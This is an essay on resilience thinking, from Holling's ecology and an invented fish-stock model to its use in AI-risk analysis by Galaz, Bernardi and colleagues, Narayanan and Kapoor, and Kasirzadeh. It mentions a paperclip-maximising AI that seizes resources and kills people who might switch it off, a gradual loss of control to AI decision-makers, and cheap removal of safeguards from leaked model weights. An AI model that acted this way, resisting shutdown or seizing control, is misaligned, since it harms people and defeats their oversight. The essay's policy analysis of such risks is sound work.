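# Critiques of resilience thinking and their force against resilience-based analysis of AI risk

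## What is resilience thinking?

Resilience thinking is an approach to studying systems under disturbance. It began in ecology in the early 1970s, as a way to work out how much disturbance a forest, a lake or a fish population can take before it turns into something else. Planners and policymakers have since applied it to climate adaptation, disaster management and national security, and more recently researchers have applied it to the risks of artificial intelligence, from those in automated farming to society-wide shocks. The word "resilience" has picked up several meanings, and many of the disputes about it depend on which meaning a writer has in mind.

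### Holling's distinction

Resilience thinking goes back to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who argued in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) that ecology had inherited from physics a habit of looking for equilibrium and measuring departures from it. That habit suits a device engineered to do a fixed job under predictable conditions better than it suits a forest, which weather, fire and insects keep disturbing. For a forest, it is more useful to ask whether it will survive those disturbances.

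He therefore gave the two concerns separate names. Stability is the ability of a system to return to equilibrium after a temporary disturbance. The faster a system returns and the less it fluctuates, the more stable it is. Resilience is the ability to absorb change and disturbance while keeping the same relationships between populations.

His main illustration was the spruce budworm, an insect of the fir and spruce forests of eastern Canada. Predators and parasites normally keep the budworm rare, and between outbreaks fir crowds out spruce and birch. When a run of dry years coincides with large stands of mature fir, the budworm multiplies faster than its enemies can control. It kills much of the fir, and its numbers then collapse for lack of food. Spruce and birch, which suffer less, then have room to grow, and young fir grows up again underneath. Holling counted six such outbreaks since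 the early 1700s. The insect's numbers are wildly unstable, but the outbreaks keep all the species in the forest, and Holling concluded that "it is because of this instability that it has an enormous resilience."

Holling found the opposite case in the fisheries of the North American Great Lakes. Lake Michigan yielded around six million pounds of lake trout a year from 1898 to 1940. Catches then rose for four years, and by the 1950s the trout had almost vanished. The apparent trigger was the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the lakes after a canal was built, though there were very few lampreys at the time. Holling thought that decades of heavy fishing had already reduced the trout's resilience while the catch still looked healthy, so that some other accident would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had never arrived. In Lake Erie, the herring crashed in the 1920s and did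 not recover even after fishing eased.

Holling explained a system's failure to return to its earlier state with the idea of a domain of attraction, a range of conditions within which the system tends towards the same pattern of behaviour. The edge of this range is a threshold beyond which the system does not return by itself. Ecologists call the lasting change that results a "regime shift". How often real ecosystems behave this way is disputed, but nearly all later work building on Holling's paper relies on the idea of a threshold with different states on either side.

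### Engineering and ecological resilience

By the 1990s ecologists were using "resilience" for both of the properties that Holling had tried to keep apart. In *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*, Holling (1996) accepted both uses and gave each its own name. Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its earlier state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance a system can take before it moves to a different state.

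He traced the split to an assumption about how many stable states a system has. If it has only one, it will always return there eventually, so speed of return is the natural thing to measure. If it has several, quick recovery from small disturbances is little reassurance, because a larger one may move the system permanently into a different state. On his account, engineers want designs that do not fail, while ecologists who have watched fisheries collapse look for designs that can fail without disaster.

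Management can raise one kind of resilience while lowering the other. Wild herds on the dry grasslands of east and south Africa used to graze in short, intense bursts. Juicy, fast-growing grasses did best between bursts, while deep-rooted grasses that survive drought did best during them, so both persisted. Ranchers then put cattle on the land at a steady, moderate density. Production became more constant and, for a while, higher, but the deep-rooted grasses lost ground without the bursts. When a drought came that the old mixture would have survived, woody shrubs could take over.

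### A worked example

A small invented model shows how the two properties come apart. Let x be the condition of some system, say a fish stock as a share of its healthy size, so that x = 1 is the good state and x = 0 is collapse. Suppose x changes over time according to

dx/dt = r·x(x − a)(1 − x)

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes, r sets the general pace, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The rate is zero when x is 0, a or 1. Between a and 1, every factor on the right is positive, so x rises towards 1. Between 0 and a, the middle factor is negative, so x falls towards 0, which makes a the threshold. A stock that starts at 1 can lose any amount less than 1 − a and still recover unaided, so this safe margin of 1 − a directly measures its ecological resilience.

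For engineering resilience we need the speed of return. Write u for the gap between x and 1. When u is very small, the equation reduces to du/dt ≈ −r(1 − a)u, which means that the gap closes at the rate r(1 − a). Now take two systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pace r | 2 | 0.5 |
| Threshold a | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Return rate r(1 − a) | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Safe margin 1 − a | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| After a sudden loss of 0.3 | x = 0.7, below the threshold: collapse | x = 0.7, above the threshold: recovery |

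A recovers faster from slight disturbances, so a manager who had seen only those would rank it as more resilient than B. But the shock of 0.3 destroys A, while B survives. A's advantage in speed also disappears once x falls below about 0.93, because A is then close enough to its threshold for the pull towards recovery to weaken. After a loss of 0.1, for example, A recovers at 0.018 per unit of time and B at 0.0225.

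The same equation reproduces Holling's account of the Great Lakes. Suppose some slow pressure raises B's threshold from 0.4 to 0.75. The stock stays at x = 1, so a count of fish would show nothing wrong. But the margin has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.25, and the shock that B used to survive would now push it below its threshold. Removing the shock afterwards would not help, because the stock would keep declining until somebody restocked it past the threshold or lowered the threshold.

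The example is simple because I wrote the threshold into the equation. In a real lake or economy, the analyst is not given a value for a, and there may be no single x.

### Systems with people in them

Holling's early models contained predators and prey, and treated people as an outside force that fished or grazed cattle. Later authors included people in the system. A social-ecological system consists of people and the ecosystems they depend on, treated as one system because each keeps altering the other. *Resilience Thinking* (Folke, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) defends this step with the case of the Goulburn-Broken catchment, an Australian farming region that produces a quarter of the state of Victoria's export earnings. Its farms seem to thrive as businesses, but farmers have cleared native vegetation and irrigated heavily, which has raised the water table and caused serious salt problems.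 An analyst who left out either the export markets or the groundwater would miss the danger.

The most widely used definition of resilience for such systems comes from Walker, Holling and colleagues (2004), whose *Resilience, Adaptability and Transformability in Social–ecological Systems* defines it as the capacity of a system to absorb disturbance and reorganise while keeping essentially the same function, structure, identity and feedbacks. They divide it into four aspects, the first three of which have rough counterparts in the model above. Latitude is how far the system can move before it loses the ability to recover, and precariousness is how near it currently is to that threshold. After the shock, B's latitude is still 0.6, but its stock is now only 0.3 from collapse. Resistance is how hard the system is to move. The fourth aspect, panarchy, is the influence of larger and smaller systems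 on the one under study, as when a distant market or an oppressive government upsets a village.

Panarchy is linked to another idea, the adaptive cycle. Walker and colleagues describe systems as passing through a growth phase and then a conservation phase, in which resources become locked up and the system becomes rigid. A sudden release follows, such as a fire or a crash, and then a reorganisation in which new arrangements can take hold. They call the cycle a metaphor based on observed changes and allow systems to skip or reverse phases. Given that much freedom, how much the cycle explains remains an open question.

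People can also act on resilience deliberately, and the literature distinguishes two abilities for doing so. The first is adaptive capacity, which Walker and colleagues call adaptability. It is the ability to adjust to change while remaining the same kind of system. For example, if fertiliser run-off has turned a clear lake murky, managers can treat the water with chemicals that bind phosphorus, which pushes the lake back towards its clear state. Farmers upstream can also change what they put on their fields, which makes the clear state easier to keep. Both count as adaptation because the goal is still the same kind of lake.

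Transformability is the ability to create a different kind of system when the present one is untenable or unwanted. In south-eastern Zimbabwe, decades of cattle ranching had degraded the rangeland, and the terms of trade had turned against ranchers. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, many of them took down their fences, removed their livestock and merged their ranches into a few wildlife conservancies that earned their income from tourism and hunting. This was a different kind of system, which could no longer be described by its grass, shrubs and cattle.

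Walker and colleagues concede that the line between an adjusted system and a new one can be fuzzy. They also say that "resilience is not always a good thing", since an undesirable state may be very hard to leave. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* gives fossil fuel economies and industrial agriculture as examples of such states. Folke and colleagues go further and make transformation a condition of resilience, because smaller systems may have to change radically so that a larger one, ultimately the Earth's climate and biosphere, can stay as it is. Critics question whether "resilience" can cover both persistence and radical change without losing its meaning.

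### Known shocks and unknown ones

Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues (2012), in *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events*, distinguish specified from general resilience. Specified resilience is the resilience of a particular part of a system to a particular kind of disturbance. General resilience is the capacity to cope with shocks of all kinds, including unforeseen ones. They illustrate the difference with Japan's coastal defences in 2011. Engineers had built sea walls for a maximum expected wave of 5.7 metres, which provided specified resilience to waves up to that height. The tsunami that followed the Honshu earthquake reached 14 metres and knocked out backup generators at nuclear power stations sited on the assumption that the walls would hold.

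Building specified resilience can weaken general resilience. Folke and colleagues give the example of European travel, which had come to rely more on aircraft and less on ground and water transport. Air travel handled its usual disruptions well, but when ash from an Icelandic volcano grounded flights in 2010, the travel system had few alternatives.

People cannot plan for a shock they have not imagined, so Carpenter and colleagues list conditions that should help with most shocks: diversity, modularity, openness, reserves, feedbacks, nestedness, monitoring, leadership and trust. Modularity means that parts of the system can be isolated from one another, as firebreaks divide a forest. Nestedness means that authorities exist at several levels, so that a response can match the size of the problem. Some of these conditions conflict. A region that trades freely gets help quickly when it is in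 trouble, but it is also more exposed to its neighbours' banking crises. Carpenter and colleagues offer no formula for the right balance and call the question a research frontier.

Some authors reserve the word "resilience" for a general capacity to adapt. In *The need for general adaptive capacity*, Scharte (2024) argues that a bridge with a fixed load limit is robust up to that limit but not resilient, because it cannot adapt to anything its designers did not plan for. The traffic system around it can be resilient, since drivers and repair crews find other ways when the bridge is down. Engineers who call a bridge resilient are using a different concept, and by Scharte's account they are not wrong.

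### Of what, to what, keeping what?

Because resilience has so many meanings, it helps to state claims about it in a common form. Thorén and Olsson (2017), in *Is resilience a normative concept?*, provide one from earlier work by Thorén, a philosopher. Resilience is the ability of a system S to absorb a disturbance D while keeping some property I. The letter I suggests identity, but it can stand for anything one might want to preserve, such as a structure, a function, or the value of a variable.

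They illustrate this with an egg and a tennis ball. Let D be the pressure of two fingers and I an unbroken shell. The ball survives a harder squeeze than the egg because its shell bends. Its flexibility makes it resilient, in the sense that one thing has to change so that another can stay the same. The disturbance must also be one that affects the system, so they do not count an office chair as psychologically resilient to abuse on social media.

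Whether a system counts as resilient depends largely on the choice of I. The budworm forest fails the test every few decades if I is the number of budworms, but it has passed for centuries if I is the mixture of fir, spruce, birch and insects. The choice is harder when the system is made up of people. Thorén and Olsson imagine a coastal community that moves away after a series of storms. If living in that place is essential to the community, it has collapsed. If what matters is that its members are safe and still together, it has adapted. The meaning of "resilience" does not determine which description is correct. It is a separate question whether the choice is always a value judgement.

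Ecological resilience fits the schema directly. In the fish model, S is the stock, D is a sudden loss, and I is the property of staying above the threshold. Engineering resilience fits badly, because a system that leaves its reference state and quickly returns has not kept that state through the disturbance. General resilience deliberately leaves D open, so claims about it need to be especially clear about S and I, or there is very little to check.

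### Four objections

Four complaints recur in the critical literature. The first is vagueness. Brand and Jax (2007) warned that the meaning of resilience was becoming "increasingly vague and unspecified" as authors turned it from a defined property into a general perspective. The second is that the theory is hard to falsify, since analysts often recognise a threshold only after a system has crossed it and can fit almost any history to the adaptive cycle. The third is that a concept built around persistence favours the existing order, whatever its merits. Fourth, social scientists object that talk of "the system" ignores who has the power to decide what the system must preserve, and who bears the burden of preserving it.

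## How is resilience used to analyse AI risk?

How much these critiques matter for AI depends on how people writing about AI use resilience, which varies considerably. In social-ecological analyses, researchers ask how AI changes the resilience of farms, forests, fisheries and cities. In societal-resilience programmes, governments and policy researchers look for ways to help societies withstand AI and adapt to it. Accumulation accounts are theories of catastrophe in which many smaller AI harms wear down society's resilience until a shock causes collapse. An ecologist would recognise most of the reasoning in the social-ecological analyses, but much less of it in the societal-resilience programmes.

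### Farms, forests and fisheries

Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, examined the systemic risks that could emerge as AI spreads into the management of land and sea. Systemic risks are those that arise from interactions across a network. The paper left aside AI's own energy use, which others had studied. Galaz works at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, and his co-authors came from engineering, public policy and agricultural research as well as ecology.

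To find out where the technology was going, the researchers searched Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and investors, and found 1,114 companies developing sensors, robots, connected devices or AI analytics for farming, forestry and aquaculture. Farming was the most prominent sector, with especially large investments in China and the United States. These data show where developers and money were, but not how the products affected any field or forest. For those effects, the paper relies on reasoning from earlier research, from which it identifies four risks.

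One risk is biased algorithms. A model trained on a large industrial farm with plenty of data may give a smallholder bad advice. Even a model that suits its location can go out of date if the ecosystem it learned from changes, sometimes through a regime shift. Users also misinterpret good systems. For example, many farmers have used precision technology to apply more nitrogen fertiliser, though it was meant to help them use less.

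Another risk is that farms will benefit unequally. Early studies found the largest savings on big farms, which can spread the fixed cost of automation over more acres. Equipment makers that also collect farm data could use that data to lock farmers into bad contracts, so giving everyone access to the technology would not guarantee fair results.

Galaz and colleagues also worry about failures that spread, since every connected sensor or tractor adds a link along which a fault or an attack can travel. In June 2021 ransomware attacks shut down many meat plants in the United States, which showed how exposed the food supply already was to digital disruption, with or without AI.

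The analysis of the remaining risk, a trade-off between efficiency and resilience, draws most heavily on ecology. AI could make farming more efficient, for example through better-timed work in each part of a field, less waste, and machines that seed and weed by themselves. Efficiency here means getting more of a few products out of the land. Efficiency may be just what people want in power grids and traffic systems, but in a living system, species that add nothing directly to the harvest still break down organic matter, control pests and pollinate crops. Industrial farming has already traded much of this diversity for high yields of a few crops. Ecosystems with fewer species are more vulnerable to a drought or a new pest, so a landscape optimised for yield may keep producing well until a shock causes a regime shift.

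Galaz and colleagues conclude that AI could speed up a loss of resilience that began long before it. If automation is most profitable on large farms, investing in it gives owners a reason to make their farms even larger and simpler. Automation may also displace what farming communities have learned over generations about coping with change, since much of that knowledge is tacit and hard to turn into data.

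This is the same argument Holling made about the African grasslands, but with a different cause. In the fish model, optimisation would raise the threshold *a* while *x* stays at 1. The claim also fits Thorén's schema, with *S* as a farmed landscape and the people who live off it, *D* as a drought or a pest, and *I* as a set of functions that includes pollination and flood control as well as this year's yield.

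The step about AI has the least evidence. Galaz and colleagues list as a research question whether adopting AI makes landscapes simpler than they would otherwise have become. They expect this to be hard to answer, because land use changes for many reasons that have little to do with technology. The theory also does not imply that AI must do harm. Galaz and colleagues cite the indigenous farming systems of Bali, where local adjustments add up to a resilient whole, and mention proposals to use AI to support such systems.

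Galaz and colleagues also searched 186 published documents on responsible AI for words about ethics and words about sustainability. The documents emphasise social matters far more than environmental ones. Galaz and colleagues call the measure rough and imperfect. It supports the claim that people drafting principles for AI were paying little attention to ecosystems, but it gives no evidence about the ecosystems themselves.

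Galaz's later work covers both the promise and the danger of AI. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025), which he led with 28 co-authors, is mainly about whether AI can help with sustainability problems. It came out of a collaboration between the Stockholm Resilience Centre, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Google DeepMind. In his book *Dark Machines*, Galaz (2025) warns that AI could accelerate the loss of resilience of both people and planet. He told the Beijer Institute (2025) that steering AI towards sustainability would take legal and economic measures, because self-regulation was not enough.

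*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, widens the argument. It takes from the 2021 paper the point that resilience often depends on diversity and redundancy, which short-term optimisation tends to remove. It adds the pressure that hardware production, data centres and waste put on ecosystems, which is much closer to the direct footprint that Galaz and colleagues had set aside. It also extends the "systemic erosion of resilience" from ecosystems to social systems, where no loss is as easy to identify as a missing pollinator.

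### Adapting to AI after its release

Societal-resilience programmes start from a different worry, that AI with dangerous abilities will reach many people whatever its developers do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways of reducing the harm. A capability-modifying intervention changes what an AI system can do or who can use it, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or restricting its release. Adaptation takes the system and its spread as given and changes other parts of society to reduce the harm that follows. The distinction copies one in climate policy, between cutting emissions and preparing for the climate change that happens anyway.

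One reason they give for expecting control at the developer to weaken is the falling cost of training. Training GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI built in 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule covering every system above a fixed level of ability would therefore apply to more and more small developers, and perhaps one day to private citizens.

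Safeguards also fail. Some developers release models without them, and a small team can often remove them cheaply if it has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Weights can leak, as those of Meta's Llama did one week after the company began offering them to researchers on request. Even safeguards that work can block legitimate uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology might obstruct a bioterrorist, but it would also obstruct students and scientists working on disease.

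The cost figures show that existing AI abilities get cheaper over time, but not that small developers will catch up with the leaders. Bernardi and colleagues accept that controls on the most capable systems may stay feasible for longer. They recommend that companies release such systems in stages, to give society time to adapt before the same abilities become common.

One method traces a harm through five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. For example, a criminal might use an AI model to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if a recipient falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's systems. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the stolen documents and copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

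Adaptation can break this chain in three places. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the company might hide its staff's contact details, and the state might threaten punishment. Defence is meant to stop the emails from working once they arrive, for instance by training staff or letting very few people see sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage once the criminal is inside. For example, the company could have kept some false documents on its servers so that the buyer could not trust what it had bought.

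Bernardi and colleagues apply the same method to election manipulation, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. For loss of control, avoidance means limiting automation in important decisions until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new medicines. Defence means keeping people involved in decisions and auditing the results. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI system from its role, as competition authorities break up companies. Bernardi and colleagues use these examples only to illustrate how to look for measures, and do not claim that the threats are likely or that the measures would work.

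They introduce resilience late in their argument, calling a society resilient to advanced AI if it has a strong capacity to adapt. Adapting, they write, means repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and measuring their effects. This capacity resembles what Walker and colleagues call adaptability, but without the condition that the system must remain the same kind of system. The argument does not include alternative stable states. The closest it comes to a threshold is the worry that some harms could become irreversible while society is slow to respond. For example, mass unemployment could lead to unrest that is harder to deal with than the first job losses.

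This use of resilience borrows little from ecology. In Thorén's terms, the system S is a society, the disturbance D is an AI capability that has already spread, and the thing to be maintained, I, is roughly an acceptable level of expected harm. A society that reorganised its elections, police and labour market to keep that harm low would count as more resilient.

### What governments are being asked to build

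The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) assesses general-purpose AI, with guidance from more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. It defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to AI-related shocks and harms. Possible measures can be grouped by which of these four functions they serve. The report treats resilience as an extra layer of defence for when technical safeguards fail.

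| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled biological attack | Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Early detection, contact tracing and quarantine | Use stockpiled vaccines and medicines | Strengthen international biosecurity governance |
| AI-enabled cyberattack | Require several proofs of identity at login; find and patch weaknesses | Isolate infected systems while backups keep critical services running | Rebuild from offline copies without paying a ransom | Reward good security; report incidents |
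| Job losses | Monitor skills to identify occupations at risk | Unemployment insurance; training partnerships | Retraining and redevelopment | Lifelong learning |

Two of these columns closely resemble concepts from ecology. Absorbing a shock while critical functions continue is close to Holling's resilience, and restoring normal function afterwards is close to engineering resilience. Adapting is broader here than it is for Walker and colleagues, because it includes transforming societal systems so that future shocks do less damage. The "resist" column fits the ecological concepts badly, because resistance in Walker and colleagues' sense matters only once something disturbs the system. Screening DNA orders makes a disturbance less likely, which is called prevention in ordinary risk management. In this framework, "resilience" therefore covers almost anything a society might do about a risk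 outside the AI developer's control.

The four functions also interact across sectors. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. A plan for airports alone would not have addressed this problem.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". Response plans for cyberattacks are fairly mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. The table's examples for biological attacks and cyberattacks come from precedents without AI. Research on disasters, climate, health and business gives some reason to expect such measures to help, but there is little direct evidence that they reduce harm from AI. Measures are difficult to design because researchers do not yet know which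 AI risks are most likely or most serious. Indicators of a society's readiness, like those in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), are new. Companies and governments have begun to fund this work, but they spend far less on it than on AI itself.

AI may also help with defence. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting a software flaw. But attackers can also use AI to find flaws, and at least one study suggests that in biosecurity they already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends work on resilience "particularly when prevention is difficult", and urges immediate work on cyber threats after Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, to prepare for the next generation of such threats. It also concedes that preparing for unknown incidents is hard. Carpenter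 and colleagues had this problem in mind when they distinguished general from specified resilience.

### Resilience in place of control

Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to control over AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor instead make resilience the overall approach to catastrophic risk, and they think most attempts to restrict who has powerful AI would make society less resilient. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform the economy, but slowly, because people and organisations take decades to change how they work.

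Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience begins with uncertainty. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They draw on the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who compare four ways to govern a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution require regulators to know the dangers in advance. Liability works after the fact, but it is often unclear what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Resilience means preparing beforehand to limit damage that nobody can predict exactly.

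Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. One protects democratic foundations such as a free press and fair labour markets. Another builds the capacity to act, through research funding, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government. A third consists of direct safeguards, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these three groups to be worth having whatever AI becomes. The fourth group includes open release of models, more competition among developers and several regulators in place of one. These measures would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

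They criticise nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit the number of actors with powerful AI, such as licences for developers, bans on publishing model weights and export controls. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher as the cost of building them fell. Restriction would also concentrate the market, and a flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If the restricted model leaked, a society that had relied on secrecy would have few other defences.

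In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) support this with the history of cybersecurity. Worms and automated tools for finding flaws once gave attackers new powers. Defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster patching and payments to people who reported flaws, and the same automated tools became a core part of the defence. The transition was painful, and for a time fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. For biological attacks, where there is no comparable history of defenders gaining from the same tools, they point to the steps an attacker must take after getting the information, such as buying materials and obtaining equipment, where governments can act without intervening in AI models.

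The value of a restriction depends largely on how long it can last. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. If that is right, controls can give defenders a little time but cannot replace defence. Even a short delay might matter a great deal if a superintelligent system is a real possibility. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation would be appealing, and possibly necessary, on that view, but they reject the view. They also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience, because it requires many agencies and organisations to act together, whereas a restriction needs only a decision by the executive.

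The 2025 essay's definition of resilience comes from Marchant and Stevens and is almost identical to that of Walker and colleagues. Little in the policy list depends on that definition, and nothing in the list specifies which identity a society should keep or how near a threshold it might be. The 2026 essay leaves out structure and identity and defines resilience as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. The influence of ecology is clearer in the objection to single points of failure, which is close to Carpenter and colleagues' advice on diversity and modularity.

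### Collapse by accumulation

Arguments about AI and human extinction usually involve one overwhelming event. In a well-known example, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources and kills people who might switch it off. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this view the decisive hypothesis. She defines an existential risk as one that could end in extinction or in an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that AI could bring this about without superintelligence, through a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

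In her account, several AI systems first cause local damage, in financial markets or public debate, for example. The damage then spreads through the connections between the economy, politics and the military. Disruptions that meet can reinforce one another. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more, which further weakens democratic institutions. As these feedback loops build up, society loses its ability to correct itself. Eventually it passes a threshold, and a shock it would once have survived sets off failures across society.

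She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable. Riots break out among people who no longer trust the news or their governments, states cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

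The fish model can illustrate the argument, again with invented numbers. System B began with its threshold at 0.4 and survived a shock of 0.3. Suppose that each AI harm raises the threshold by 0.05. B still survives the same shock after five harms, lands exactly on the threshold after six, and collapses after seven. If the harms compound, so that each raises the threshold by 50% more than the one before, the shock causes B to collapse after only four. But if people repair each harm before the next arrives, the threshold stays close to 0.4. The argument therefore depends on harms compounding, or at least arriving faster than societies can repair them. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is towards fragility.

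Her scenario shows how earlier harms and a trigger could combine to cause a collapse, but it does not cleanly separate their effects. The hypothesis is interesting because it implies that a modest shock could bring down a weakened society, yet the trigger in the story is a devastating attack on three continents. A shock greater than 0.6 would have destroyed B even before any harm had occurred.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity ending. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as the global spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The second is that such a process is too complex to predict. She replies that this complexity is the reason to build monitoring across sectors, much as financial regulators track risk in the banking system. She would combine this with central oversight of the most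 advanced AI, since the decisive hypothesis might also be true.

Her account has more in common with ecological theory than the policy programmes do. It follows the same course of events that Holling described for the Lake Michigan trout. Her tools come mostly from systems analysis, which studies how connected parts affect one another, and she also cites research on critical transitions and climate tipping points. In Thorén's terms, S is global civilisation, D is whatever shock arrives last, and I is civilisation's ability to recover. Unlike an ecologist with a long record of catches, she has no series of past cases to work from. She leaves the location of the thresholds to later research and suggests using simulations to start refining the hypothesis.

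## Is resilience too vague to guide analysis?

Complaints that "resilience" has too many meanings are older than its use in ecology. In 1948 the textile researcher Hoffman objected that the word meant different things to different people. A physicist would call a quartz ball resilient because it bounces many times on a quartz plate and loses little energy. A carpet manufacturer, who wants a material that gives underfoot, would rate the same quartz at zero. Thorén and Persson (2015) recount this objection in a philosophical study, published in *Resilience*, of how scientists define the word.

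The physicist and the manufacturer each meant something measurable by "resilient," so their different meanings would have caused trouble only if they had dealt with each other, for example over an order for flooring. Critics of resilience thinking make the more serious complaint that the word is often too vague to settle whether a system is resilient at all.

### How the meaning spread

Klein, Nicholls and Thomalla (2003), in *Resilience to natural hazards*, asked how useful the concept was for coastal megacities exposed to dangerous weather. Some analysts used "resilience" for one attribute of a system, while others used it as an umbrella term for several. Klein and his co-authors thought the definition had become so broad that it meant almost nothing. The attributes under an umbrella term can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a city builds higher sea walls and its residents stop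 preparing for floods. The city now resists more storms but recovers more slowly from any flood that gets over the walls. Under an umbrella definition, it is unclear whether the city has become more resilient.

Brand and Jax (2007), in *Focusing the Meaning(s) of Resilience*, sorted definitions of resilience in sustainability science by how far each one contained a judgement about what is good. Descriptive definitions, such as Holling's original one, describe a property a scientist can look for, without implying that it is desirable. Normative definitions make resilience a goal, and hybrid definitions mix description with evaluation.

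Their example of lost meaning is a 2005 paper by Hughes and colleagues, which used "resilience" to connect ecology with governance, economics and society. The term covered everything from international aid and leadership to species diversity. Brand and Jax argue that a concept this broad must logically lose specific content. It is then hard to decide whether a given state is resilient, or how resilient it is.

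The logical point is too strong, because a term can apply to almost everything and still be useful. Almost every object has mass, but a scale can measure how much. Breadth becomes a problem when people put a word to new uses without a rule for applying it to them. Aid, leadership and diversity may all help a region cope with shocks, but calling all of them resilience confuses the ability to cope with its causes. It also provides no way to weigh more of one against less of another.

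Counting definitions does not establish vagueness either. A 1997 survey by Grimm and Wissel, which Thorén and Persson cite, found 163 definitions and 70 terms connected with stability in ecology. Ecologists could live with this variety because they often worked with mathematical models whose equations fixed what each term meant. People planning for climate change usually have no such equations. In a review of definitions in climate research, Aldunce (2014) warned that ambiguity could distract and even paralyse researchers and practitioners trying to put plans into practice. Case studies would be needed to show how often this happens.

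### What a loose definition is good for

In a 2012 article that Thorén and Persson discuss, Strunz called resilience "polysemous", meaning that it has many similar meanings that are hard to distinguish. He thought this was harmless in some settings, such as research done in contact with the people it affects. A farmer, a hydrologist and a water company can discuss the resilience of their valley well before they agree on a definition, and demanding precision at the first meeting might end the conversation.

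Brand and Jax accept much of this. They describe the loose sense as a boundary object, something that several groups share but interpret differently. Under their proposal, scientists would keep a clear, measurable concept for research, and the loose one would help people from different fields talk to each other. This works only if everyone knows which sense is in use. A government strategy that cites Holling and then uses "resilient" to mean "strong" gains credibility from research that it does not apply.

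Thorén and Persson defend loose definitions in another way, by asking what a definition is for. An ostensive definition picks out something in the world for study, as pointing does. "Large, striped cats that live in India" will lead you to a tiger, although tigers also live elsewhere. If zoologists discovered that tigers were dogs, they would correct the definition rather than conclude that tigers do not exist. A stipulative definition instead fixes what a word means. If an engine is defined as a device that converts one form of energy into another, no discovery about engines could show that definition to be mistaken.

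Psychologists often define resilience by pointing to examples. They noticed that some children who grew up in terrible conditions became healthy adults, and wanted to know why. At first they called these children "invulnerable", but in the 1980s they moved away from that word, partly because it implied that a child's resistance to stress was absolute and fixed. Ecologists have more often stipulated a definition, because they wanted to separate one kind of stability from another.

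This distinction limits what critics can prove by comparing definitions. If researchers are describing the same phenomenon, their definitions can be partial or even false and still identify it. But if they are stipulating what they mean by "resilience", definitions that are worded differently can refer to different concepts.

Neither kind of definition is easy for writers on AI to use. To define resilience to AI by example, they would need cases like the children the psychologists studied. They mostly have pandemics, hurricanes and cyberattacks that did not involve AI, and they must assume that whatever got societies through those is also what societies will need to cope with AI.

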